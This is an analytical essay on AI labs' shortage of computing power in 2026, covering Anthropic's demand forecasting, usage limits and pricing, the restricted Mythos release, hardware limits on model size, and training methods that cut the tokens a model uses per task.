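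If the company had bet on two more years of tenfold growth, it would have expected revenue of $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and it would have had to order $1 trillion a year of computing power to match. If revenue then grew only fivefold a year, it would reach about $250 billion. Amodei said that even $800 billion in revenue wouldn't be enough to save the company from bankruptcy. If it orders too little, it only loses sales. A careful buyer therefore orders less than its most optimistic forecast calls for, and runs short of computing power if that forecast comes true.

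Amodei also used made-up round numbers to describe how a wrong forecast of demand affects research. In his example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on computing power. Half of it serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half goes to research, so the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. If customers instead want $200 billion worth of service, serving them takes about $67 billion of the computing power, which leaves $33 billion for research and doubles the profit. If they want only $90 billion worth, serving them takes $30 billion, which leaves $70 billion for research, and the lab loses $10 billion. In this example, a shortage affects researchers first and reaches customers only when the lab won't take more chips from research.

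Anthropic's limits on customer usage in 2026 are stronger evidence that computing power holds the labs back than they seem. Anthropic had research chips it could have switched to serving customers, yet customers still hit the limits. Either it couldn't switch enough chips quickly, or it thought the research was worth more than the extra sales.

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had ordered enough computing power for strong growth, but not for another full year of tenfold growth, and guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Instead it sped up, with annualized revenue rising from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI. Revenue that triples every quarter grows about 80-fold in a year. Nobody expected that pace to last, but to support it, Anthropic would have had to order the chips in 2024 or 2025.

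Anthropic then bought as much computing power as it could. In April it expanded its deals with Amazon and Google and added the cloud company CoreWeave as a supplier. The SpaceX deal followed soon after. Anthropic's spending on computing roughly doubled from the first quarter to the second.

Growth slowed soon afterwards. In Cape Fear Advisors' reading, revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. If the second quarter's growth rate continued for a year, revenue would multiply by about 36, but at the third quarter's rate it would multiply by less than five. An order for computing power based on either rate would have been badly wrong for the other, which helps explain why Amodei described a "hellish demand prediction problem".

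Anthropic's customers don't share much of the risk. Kahn reports that as of June 2026 they had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services, while Anthropic had commitments of at least $475 billion. The company has started offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum. Those deals would make forecasting easier, but they would have to become many times larger to cover the cost of the chips.

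### Chips the labs don't have

A lab can run short while the world has plenty of chips, because most of them belong to or work for somebody else. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each of five leading labs was using in December 2025, for research and customers together. It starts from the electrical power of their data centers where the labs have disclosed it, and fills in the rest from financial filings, outside analysts and its own studies of large sites. The unit is the equivalent of one H100:

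| Lab | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX's AI lab | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimates for Google and Meta are rough because both companies also use chips for tasks such as ranking posts and choosing ads, and Google rents many out. OpenAI's estimate is the firmest because the company disclosed that its data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

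Together the five labs had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, but chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were in operation, of which the five labs had 38%. If it takes two quarters, 12 million were in operation and the labs had 51%. Epoch AI concludes that they probably had less than half. Smaller AI companies, open models, image and video generators, and recommendation systems probably used much of the rest.

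This weakens the claim that the world can't make enough chips for the labs. It doesn't show that the labs had enough, since a chip that Meta is using to rank videos isn't available to serve Claude customers. But companies can rent existing chips to each other much faster than anyone can build a data center. At the end of 2025, SpaceX's AI lab did most of its computing at its two Colossus sites. By May 2026, SpaceX had agreed to rent all of the first site and part of the second to Anthropic, a competitor. Other owners might also rent out their chips if the price were high enough.

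That source of supply would eventually run out. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry, which already spends close to $1 trillion a year on chips and data centers.

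Their recent growth is close to that scenario. Josh You, also of Epoch AI, finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is increasing threefold a year. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### How long the shortage will last

The technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks the shortage of computing power is temporary. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, he agrees that supply is tight but attributes the shortage of early 2026 to a single use, software development, which he calls a fairly small field. At least a trillion dollars' worth of data centers is on the way, and software for running models keeps getting more efficient. If no comparable use emerges, supply should catch up.

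Evans compares AI with mobile data. When smartphones spread, traffic overwhelmed the networks, and carriers rushed to add equipment and change their prices. Traffic later rose by several orders of magnitude, and the networks carried it. He thinks this is a better comparison than the fiber-optic cables of the 1990s, which companies laid far ahead of demand. Most of the cost of fiber was also the fixed cost of digging, whereas serving more tokens always takes more chips.

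His case depends on there being no second big use, and he admits he doesn't know whether there is one. He thinks a consumer product that hundreds of millions of people used daily would overwhelm today's data centers at any price. A new technique could cut the computing needed by 90% next month, double demand, or do both. He also dates the capacity shortage to 2022, so a shortage he considers temporary has already lasted four years. Other uses may have taken up the spare capacity each time, or the same use may have kept growing.

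Epoch AI, by contrast, forecasts a crunch on the assumption that demand will keep growing at its recent pace. If 14 million programmers could use up most of the newest chips, as the estimate above suggests, one profession is enough to keep the labs at capacity for a while. But the number of programmers can't grow tenfold a year, so the growth would have to come from each one using far more computing power.

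Anthropic plans much slower growth. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*, puts the company's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. Capacity would therefore grow 3.6-fold in 2026, 1.9-fold in 2027 and about 1.6-fold in 2028. Computing power would grow faster than this because newer chips do more with each watt, but still far less than tenfold. At the third quarter's growth rate, demand would still exceed planned capacity in 2027. If demand growth keeps slowing, planned capacity could be about right.

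The chips may also not arrive on time. In October, dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) described the company as struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Dmytro Syzov of the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal's account of the prospectus, says this is because the three increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor. If so, Anthropic could be short of chips even when the market has plenty. It also rents from smaller companies and plans its own data centers, as Forlini reports, but it worries that some of those companies have a limited track record.

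Those operators depend on borrowed money. In August, Epoch AI argued that financing was unlikely to be the next obstacle. Lenders had put up nearly $50 billion for a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. The chip designer Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt for the chips, at interest rates of 5.75% or less, but investors also supplied $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5%.

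By the autumn, lenders were becoming fearful and exasperated, according to Hoffman (2026) in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*. AI-related shares fell sharply in October and November. By mid-November, according to Patience, CoreWeave's unsecured bonds were yielding around 15%, and Nvidia had announced that its support for smaller cloud companies would be "disciplined and selective".

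Anthropic isn't short of money, but its suppliers may not deliver. It had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, and Patience reports that it raised about $81 billion more when it listed its shares in November. Lambda missed a deadline for leasing a site, so Anthropic may now cancel a $34.9 billion contract, and up to $44.6 billion contracted with Nscale depends on loans that Nscale hasn't found. Tighter lending would therefore prolong the computing shortage by delaying data centers, and would shorten it only if customers also cut their AI budgets.

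In the filing that Cape Fear Advisors read, $213.8 billion of roughly $895 billion in commitments is conditional or can be canceled. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that before October 2027, so most of the capacity at risk is more than a year away. Anthropic could lose the SpaceX chips sooner. The two SpaceX agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can give notice on the first from January 2027 and on the second from March. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop them as soon as cheaper long-term chips are running. If those chips are late, Anthropic will probably have to keep paying the higher price. If SpaceX takes its chips back, Anthropic could lose all of that capacity by the end of May 2027.

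## How scarcity decides which models are offered, and to whom

Until more chips arrive, a lab whose chips are all in use has to leave some demand unmet, but it can choose whose. It can raise the price, cap how much each customer uses, or withhold a model from most customers. It can also reduce the computing power each request needs by steering people to smaller models, having the model reason less by default, or building a smaller flagship model.

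Raising prices affects customers who pay by the token and drives away those whose work earns them the least, while the lab makes more money from the same chips. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it charged twice as much per token as for Claude Opus 4.8, its next-best model, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

Usage caps mostly affect heavy users on flat subscriptions. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for its Pro and Max plans and estimated that they would apply to fewer than 5% of subscribers. According to the announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), one customer had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan. A cap like this restricts heavy users regardless of how valuable their work is.

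When a lab restricts who can use a model, excluded customers can't buy access at any price, and the lab gives up the revenue they would have brought in. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos in this way in April 2026.

Steering people to a smaller model does them little harm if it can do the job. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe Opus 5, released in July 2026, as close to Fable 5 at half the price. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* rates it better than Fable 5 at many tasks. Opus 5.5, released in September, performs at about the level of Fable 5.1 on most work and is 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5. People with unusually hard problems lose out, and they may not notice that a larger model would have done better.

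Lowering the default reasoning effort saves output tokens on every request where the user leaves the setting alone. But those users get worse answers to hard questions, and people outside the lab can't easily tell a lower default from a change in the model. Anthropic cut the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium in early March 2026 and reversed the change on April 7, as it disclosed that month in a postmortem on the product's quality. Since July 2026, administrators of Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to make a similar choice for their staff by deciding which models and effort levels they can use. If administrators choose a lower level, the employer saves money and Anthropic uses less computing power, but the employee may get a less careful answer.

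A lab that trains a smaller flagship model can serve more customers, but they all get a weaker model than the lab could have trained. The lab has to make this choice long before release. OpenAI may have been in this position in 2025. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nesov (2026) guesses that GPT-5.1 was built on the same base model as GPT-4o, and that this base model was smaller than its training compute justified.

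### Limits by the hour and by the week

The two main kinds of subscription limit are five-hour and weekly allowances. A five-hour allowance spreads requests over the day, which helps when a lab's servers are full only at busy times. A weekly allowance holds down the total number of requests.

Anthropic's peak-hour rule of late March 2026 lasted about six weeks. On May 6, Anthropic removed it from Claude Code for Pro and Max subscribers and doubled the five-hour limits on paid plans, but free users got no increase. It also raised API limits for its Opus models. For the lowest tier of API customers, the input tokens allowed per minute rose 16-fold and the output tokens tenfold, based on the percentages in 9to5Google's *Claude Code is getting higher usage limits, doubled for most users*.

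Anthropic attributed these changes to its new computing power. *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* said that SpaceX's data center would give the company more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. Outsiders rarely get such direct evidence that a lab's limits depend on its chips. But Anthropic announced no change to the weekly limits that day, so subscribers could work in longer bursts but not necessarily get more done in a week.

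Other companies were short of computing power too. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and GitHub, which sells the Copilot coding assistant, were restricting services or pausing new signups to save capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic manager hints that Pro and Max plans are outgrown*. Pausing signups protects existing customers by turning new ones away. Anthropic did something similar when it briefly removed Claude Code from the $20 Pro plan for new customers, but it reversed the change after a public outcry. Its head of growth, Amol Avasare, suggested that the plans no longer matched how people used Claude.

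Changing limits also make it hard to tell subscribers what they are buying. In its help page *About Claude's Max plan usage*, Anthropic reserved the right to add weekly, monthly or per-model caps at its discretion "to manage capacity". Yet it advertised its $100 and $200 Max plans as giving five and 20 times as much usage as Pro, which was true of each five-hour session but not of the weekly limits.

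Two customers, Karl Kahn and Solomon Smith, sued over this in June 2026. They calculated that, for one Claude model, the $100 plan gave 3.5 times Pro's weekly usage and the $200 plan gave six times. If they are right, someone who moved from Pro to the $200 plan paid ten times as much for six times the weekly usage.

On November 6, Alex Tse, a federal magistrate judge in California, let customers' claims of breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation proceed, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Courthouse News. Anthropic had argued that customers should understand the advertised multiples as applying to each session, and pointed to a help page. Tse noted that the explanation was two links away from the sales pages, and found that monthly subscribers could reasonably expect the promise to hold for the month. Tse dismissed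 claims under two California laws on unfair business practices and false advertising, and rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits in the middle of a billing period. So the lawsuit threatens the way Anthropic advertised its limits more than its freedom to change them.

A week before the ruling, Anthropic had renamed the plans to Max and Ultra and lifted the five-hour limit for Ultra accounts that pass an automatic fraud check. *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026) reports that Anthropic now describes Max as offering five times Pro's usage, per session and per week, and Ultra as offering ten times Pro's weekly usage. At those multiples, the weekly allowance rises in proportion to the price.

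### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 (Quartz, 2026), and offered it only to organizations it had selected. The model was very good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it before attackers did. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover participants' use.

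Anthropic made the public release on June 9, in two versions of one underlying model. Existing partners got Mythos 5. Everyone else got Fable 5, which has separate AI systems, called classifiers, that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. The classifiers pass these requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic expected to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40% of the preview's price.

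API customers had full access from the first day. For subscribers, Anthropic planned two weeks of Fable 5 at no extra charge. It would then remove the model from their plans and restore it when it had enough capacity. Things went differently:

| From (2026) | Fable 5 for subscribers |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Available on Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans, with an end date of June 22 |
| June 12 | Unavailable to anyone |
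| July 1 | Back on paid plans for up to half the weekly limit, with an end date of July 7 |
| July 7 | End date moved to July 12 |
| July 12 | End date moved to July 19 |
| July 20 | Permanent on Max and Team Premium for up to half the weekly limit; pay-as-you-go on Pro and Team Standard |

The interruption in June was caused by US export controls, not by limited capacity. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards.

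The later extensions are better evidence about scarcity. Android Authority (2026) reported the first of them hours before subscribers were due to lose Fable. On the day of the second, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had just temporarily removed the five-hour limit from its paid plans, and that it seemed confident it could serve GPT-5.6 Sol, a comparable model, without rationing. Willison thought Anthropic was losing users because nobody knew how long subscribers would have Fable. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* puts the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol at a third of Fable's.

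Anthropic itself said that demand had been unexpectedly high and hard to predict, so it had expanded access as more capacity came online, according to Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026). Both accounts are probably right, since more chips let Anthropic keep Fable in the plans and a competitor gave it a reason to do so.

Anthropic also freed some of the capacity by reducing subscribers' allowances. Until July 19, a promotion raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. If a normal week's allowance is 100 units, a Max subscriber had 150 during the promotion and could use 75 of them on Fable. From July 20, when Anthropic made the Fable allowance permanent, the same subscriber had 100 units and could use 50 on Fable, a third less than before. Pro subscribers lost their Fable allowance and got a one-time credit of $100. In *Claude make Fable 5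 permanent*, Willison (2026) wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free chips for the model.

The same arrangement still applied in December 2026 and covered Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half their weekly limit on these models, which consume it faster than other Claude models. Pro subscribers pay for Fable by usage, apart from some temporary offers after the launch of 5.2, and free users can't use it.

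API customers have done better. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that with Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic kept the base price but charged 75% less for text the model had already processed. Fable 5.2 lowered the base price to $8 and $40, about a third of what the preview had cost in April.

### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

The April restriction on Mythos quickly led to an argument about Anthropic's motives. OpenAI sent its investors a memo that week with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. In the memo, OpenAI put its 2025 computing capacity about a third above Anthropic's, based on figures in Quartz (2026). The Edge Singapore reported that OpenAI also cited the analyst Ben Thompson's suggestion that a lack of computing power might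 have influenced the decision to limit the release. In another memo, OpenAI's revenue chief told employees that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not buying enough computing power, according to the newsletter Universe of AI.

Others made the same accusation with less to gain from it. BEP Research, an investment newsletter, argued on the day of the announcement that hardware was the main reason for the restriction, citing the price as evidence. Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that by May outside analysis had suggested Mythos might be less of an advance than billed, and that the whole industry was discussing Anthropic's outages.

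Anthropic replied that it withheld Mythos purely for safety. Amodei has said that Mythos was using a tiny fraction of the company's computing power, and that withholding the model hurt Anthropic commercially.

OpenAI's memos are weak evidence because OpenAI competes with Anthropic, both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company's total capacity doesn't explain why it held back one model. Anthropic's own behavior supports the critics better. It was cutting subscribers' allowances at peak hours, so it had little spare capacity for a popular new model that takes a lot of computing power to run.

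The price is harder to interpret. Mythos Preview cost $25 and $125, five times as much as Opus. Two months later, Anthropic sold Mythos 5 for 60% less and described it as comparable to the preview or somewhat stronger. Either the preview was much more expensive to run than the new model, or its price was far above the cost. Credits covered much of the participants' use, so the price can hardly have been meant to discourage them.

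Anthropic said in April that it hoped to release models of this class widely once it had strong enough safeguards. In the month before the June launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. The US government intervened three days after the launch because it was worried about the model, although Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce what the Amazon researchers had done.

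The restriction on Mythos has also outlasted the worst of the shortage. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same prices for Mythos as for Fable 5.2, but only vetted organizations can use Mythos. The two are the same underlying model, so their tokens should need about the same amount of computing. Capacity therefore can't explain why Anthropic sells Fable to everybody but restricts Mythos.

Amodei's claim about the tiny fraction is probably true. The $100 million in credits is less than 1% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, so unless the partners bought a lot more or Mythos was sold far below cost, they can't have used much of the fleet, though this excludes use by Anthropic's own staff. But the fraction covers only the roughly 50 organizations that Anthropic let in, so it doesn't settle the critics' objection. If, for example, those organizations used 0.5% of the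 fleet and a general release had multiplied use by 60, Mythos would have needed 30% of a fleet that was already full. Whether Anthropic could have supported a general release depends on demand from the customers it kept out, which nobody could observe while they lacked access.

The June release is a partial test. By then Anthropic had begun to receive SpaceX's chips, and the price was 60% lower. Anthropic could serve API customers from the first day but was still rationing subscribers in December. A release on the same terms in April, with fewer chips, would almost certainly have needed tighter limits.

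Still, a shortage of chips doesn't explain well why Anthropic chose 50 organizations that maintain critical software. It could have earned more from the same chips by selling Mythos to anyone willing to pay $25 and $125, limiting how fast each customer could use it, and keeping it out of the subscriptions. So safety probably decided who got Mythos in April, though a lack of chips would have kept it from most subscribers anyway. The timing of the public release doesn't show which explanation is right, because the new safeguards and the new chips both arrived between April and June.

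### How large a model the hardware allows

Amodei's fraction also represents the fleet as one pool, although a very large model may run well on only some of the chips because of memory limits. If the model and its users' caches don't fit in one rack, the lab can spread the model over several racks and pass each request from one to the next, but every additional rack makes the user wait longer for each token.

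Nesov works out how far this can go. A rack of Nvidia GB200 chips has about 14 terabytes of memory, which the chips together can read from end to end in 24 milliseconds. Suppose half of it holds the model and half holds caches. Reading one rack's share of the model then takes 12 milliseconds. The caches add 12 milliseconds in total however many racks there are, because with *N* racks in line, only one in *N* of the requests is active at each rack at a given moment. One pass through the whole model therefore takes

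time per pass = 12*N* + 12 milliseconds

Nesov's target is 80 tokens per second for each user. Speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass, so each pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds. A pass takes 36 milliseconds on two racks and 48 on three, so the model can use at most two racks. Half of their memory is 14 terabytes, which holds about 28 trillion parameters at half a byte each.

By the same reasoning, the ceiling for the H100 systems of 2023 is about 1.3 trillion parameters. The GB300, the GB200's successor, has 20 terabytes per rack but takes 36 milliseconds to read it all, so the time limit allows only one rack and the ceiling drops to 20 trillion. The ceiling rises to 83 trillion for the Rubin racks that Nesov expects labs to use in 2027. A lab can exceed these ceilings if its users will accept slower answers.

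A lab also needs enough computing power to train a model of that size. Taking both into account, Nesov estimates that a flagship with about 10 trillion parameters, around 1.3 trillion of them used for each token, was feasible in 2026, and thinks Mythos 5 may be such a model. This is an outsider's inference, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

Nesov also guesses at the profit on Mythos 5, which cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.6. Anthropic probably trained it with no more than four times the compute it used for Opus 4. The best number of active parameters grows with the square root of training compute, so Mythos 5 should have at most twice as many as Opus 4. If Anthropic's gross margin on Opus 4.6 was 70%, its margin on Mythos 5 was at least that high, and it had room to charge less. The November price cut to $8 and $40 fits this, although cheaper chips or better software would also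 explain it.

I suspect the size estimate is too high. A model with 1.3 trillion active parameters needs about 40 times as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K2.6, but Fable 5 cost only about ten times as much as Kimi, judging by Epoch AI's figures for what $300 of tokens buys. If Anthropic also earns a 70% margin, its cost per unit of arithmetic would have to be less than a tenth of what Kimi's price implies for Moonshot. Moonshot's own margin or older chips could explain some of that gap, but a simpler explanation would be that Mythos is smaller than estimated.

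The ceilings matter even if the guess about Mythos is wrong, because a lab with mostly older chips could train a model of 10 trillion parameters but serve it only slowly, or to few people, until newer racks arrived. Below the ceiling, extra total parameters add little to the cost of a token, so Nesov expects labs to build close to the limit and raise it with each generation of hardware. The estimate for 2028 is a model with 240 trillion parameters, 7.9 trillion of them active, priced at perhaps $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens, about a third more than Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview.

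## How models come to need fewer tokens per task

New racks take years to arrive, but a lab can get more finished work out of the chips it already has if its next model needs fewer tokens per job. When all its chips are in use, the relevant measure is the total number of tokens per finished job, including failed attempts. Published counts usually cover a single attempt and often include only output tokens.

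Failures can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose each attempt takes *t* tokens and succeeds with probability *p*, and the user starts again after every failure. A success then takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so

tokens per completed task = *t* / *p*

A model that uses 100,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time needs 125,000 tokens per success on average. A terser model that uses 60,000 and succeeds 40% of the time needs 150,000. These figures understate the terser model's disadvantage, because they assume that someone spots every failure without extra work and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, when a model that has misunderstood a task will often misunderstand it again.

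### Rewarding short answers

Reasoning models write a lot that they could leave out. *When Less is Enough* (Chen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong high school students, reasoning models' responses were five to ten times as long as those of ordinary models of the same size, even on questions both could solve. This is partly due to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If only the final answer counts, another round of checking can help and never hurts, so responses tend to grow.

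The obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on length. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, did this with two open models from DeepSeek, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The model writes eight answers to each math problem. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

reward = 1 − α · σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the correct answers to the same problem. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, and α sets how much brevity matters. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length scores 0.90, one a standard deviation shorter scores 0.95, and one a standard deviation longer scores 0.85. Because the formula compares each answer only with others to the same problem, answers to a problem that needs 10,000 tokens get no extra penalty.

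Training can reduce accuracy even though a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, however long it is. Suppose long reasoning solves a problem 85% of the time and short reasoning solves it 80% of the time, with lengths one standard deviation above and below the mean. Long reasoning then gets an average reward of 0.73 and short reasoning gets 0.76, so training favors short reasoning despite its lower accuracy. Arora and Zanette prove that the method preserves accuracy, but only for an idealized model that can learn a correct answer to every problem.

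Training took 100 steps and about 20 hours, and the losses in accuracy were small. One of the resulting 7-billion-parameter models used about 50% fewer tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, with similar accuracy. On the harder MATH set it used 30% fewer, down from about 4,000 to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1%. On AIME it used 16% fewer and its accuracy rose slightly. A stronger penalty cut AIME answers from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, but accuracy fell by 2%. At α = 0.4 accuracy fell further, probably because the answers shrank faster than the model could adapt.

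Answers on MATH and AIME also got shorter at α = 0, with no penalty, so some of the saving came from elsewhere. Arora and Zanette suspect the reason is that the two models had only been trained to imitate a larger one and had never been through reinforcement learning. The leading labs' models have been through a great deal of it, so their answers may have less unnecessary length to cut.

The method is also easy to get wrong. Many training recipes subtract the average reward for a problem from each answer's reward, then divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all eight answers to an easy problem are correct, and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the average is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest answer then scores (α/2) ÷ (α/√12) = √3, whatever α is. A tiny length penalty therefore affects training as strongly as a large one. Accuracy dropped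 sharply when Arora and Zanette tried this, so they leave the division out.

ThinkPrune, a method covered in the survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), instead rewards a correct answer only if it fits within a token budget, and tightens the budget as training goes on. *ORION* (2025) argues that fixed budgets often make models reason too little on hard problems and too much on easy ones. The leading labs publish little about their rewards, but Arora and Zanette note that Moonshot's technical report on Kimi k1.5 describes a length penalty.

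### Spending effort where it helps

Training can cut a larger share of the text on easy problems. With a length penalty of α = 0.2, the model used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K but only 22% fewer on AIME than with the same training and no penalty. The 7-billion-parameter model took more than a page to work out 1 + 1 before training and only a few tokens afterward.

Labs also let users set the effort level. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing firm, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at all five of the model's effort settings on the firm's Intelligence Index, a weighted mix of benchmarks. The lowest setting used 13.1 million output tokens and scored 58, and the highest used 143.7 million and scored 66. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. The elevenfold difference in output tokens between the lowest and highest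 settings is much larger than the usual difference between a model and its successor. Changing the default effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in March 2026, can therefore change the load on a lab's chips more than releasing a new model would.

### Training on concise examples

A lab can also collect short solutions and train the model to imitate them. In the simplest version, the model solves each problem several times and the lab keeps the shortest correct solution. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Munkhbat and colleagues in which this kind of training produced concise reasoning. Arora and Zanette found that it did worse than cutting the model off at a fixed length. One likely reason is that the model imitates only short answers that were correct, whereas in reinforcement learning it also tries short answers that fail and receives no reward for them.

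*ORION* trains models on examples of reasoning written in a compressed symbolic notation called Mentalese, then uses reinforcement learning to give shorter correct answers a bonus.

### Taking fewer wrong turns

A stronger model may need fewer tokens even without training for brevity, because it tries fewer approaches that fail. In Arora and Zanette's tests on MATH, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model used about 5,200 tokens per problem and got 84.5% right, while the 7-billion-parameter model used about 4,000 and got 93%. Among commercial models, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in June that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 13.5 minutes per task at its highest effort setting, while the larger Opus 4.8 took 6.4, because Sonnet wrote more tokens.

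An agent's model processes the whole conversation again at every step, so reducing the number of steps cuts the total text processed by a larger proportion. If each step adds the same amount of text, an agent that takes *n* steps processes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 times that amount in total. Going from 45 steps to 24 cuts the number of steps by 47% and the text processed by 71%.

GPT-6 Astra took fewer turns per task than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of work from 44 occupations, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 took 60 turns per task. But Astra's work also rated about 45 points lower than Sol's on a chess-style scale, which would normally mean losing about 56% of direct comparisons, so some of the steps it skipped were apparently useful. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer,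 OpenAI reports that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with about 75 for Sol. Astra also succeeded more often, at 72.6% against 65.7%, so its time per success was less than half of Sol's.

### Measured token counts

*Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, an early comparison by Nous Research from the summer of 2025, tested models on five trivial knowledge questions, six math problems and a handful of logic puzzles. Several labs hide their models' reasoning, so Nous Research counted the output tokens that each provider billed. Open models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to ten times as many on questions such as what the capital of Australia is, so they sometimes cost more per question despite their lower prices per token. Newer versions of closed models also used fewer tokens than earlier ones, while newer versions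 of DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models used more.

The difference probably came from how the labs trained their models, since one of the tersest models was open. On one competition problem about apple trees, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b used 268 reasoning tokens on average, while DeepSeek's R1-0528 used 3,104. The OpenAI model wrote in clipped phrases and rechecked its result far less. A lab that serves hundreds of millions of people pays for the computing used in every unnecessary check, while a developer that gives its model away benefits mainly from high benchmark scores. The comparison used fewer than 20 questions, so the exact ratios don't mean much.

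The largest reduction in a lab's own figures came with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that it got 86.9% right on BrowseComp, which asks an agent to find obscure facts on the web, using 226,000 tokens per task. The best result for Opus 4.6 was 83.7% with 1.11 million tokens per task, 4.9 times as many. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token. If both models used a similar mix of input and output tokens, Mythos Preview cost 2% more per attempt and 2% less per correct answer.

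Some BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the web, and a model that has memorized an answer hardly needs to search for it. Anthropic estimates that memorization accounts for at most about 15% of the answers. If Mythos Preview had used no tokens on 15% of the tasks, it would have averaged 266,000 tokens per task on the rest, still less than a quarter of what Opus 4.6 used. So the efficiency gain looks real, though it comes from one benchmark that Anthropic considers close to saturation.

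Later comparisons vary considerably. Each figure in the table is the ratio of the first model to the second, with both at maximum effort. The costs for Fable 5 and Opus 5 are Artificial Analysis results reported by The Decoder, and dividing them by the price per token gives a rough token count. The token counts in the last three rows come directly from Artificial Analysis.

| Models | Test | Tokens per task | Price per token | Cost per task |
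|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview / Opus 4.6 | BrowseComp | 0.20 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Fable 5 / Opus 4.8 | Intelligence Index | about 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Opus 5 / Fable 5 | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | about 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
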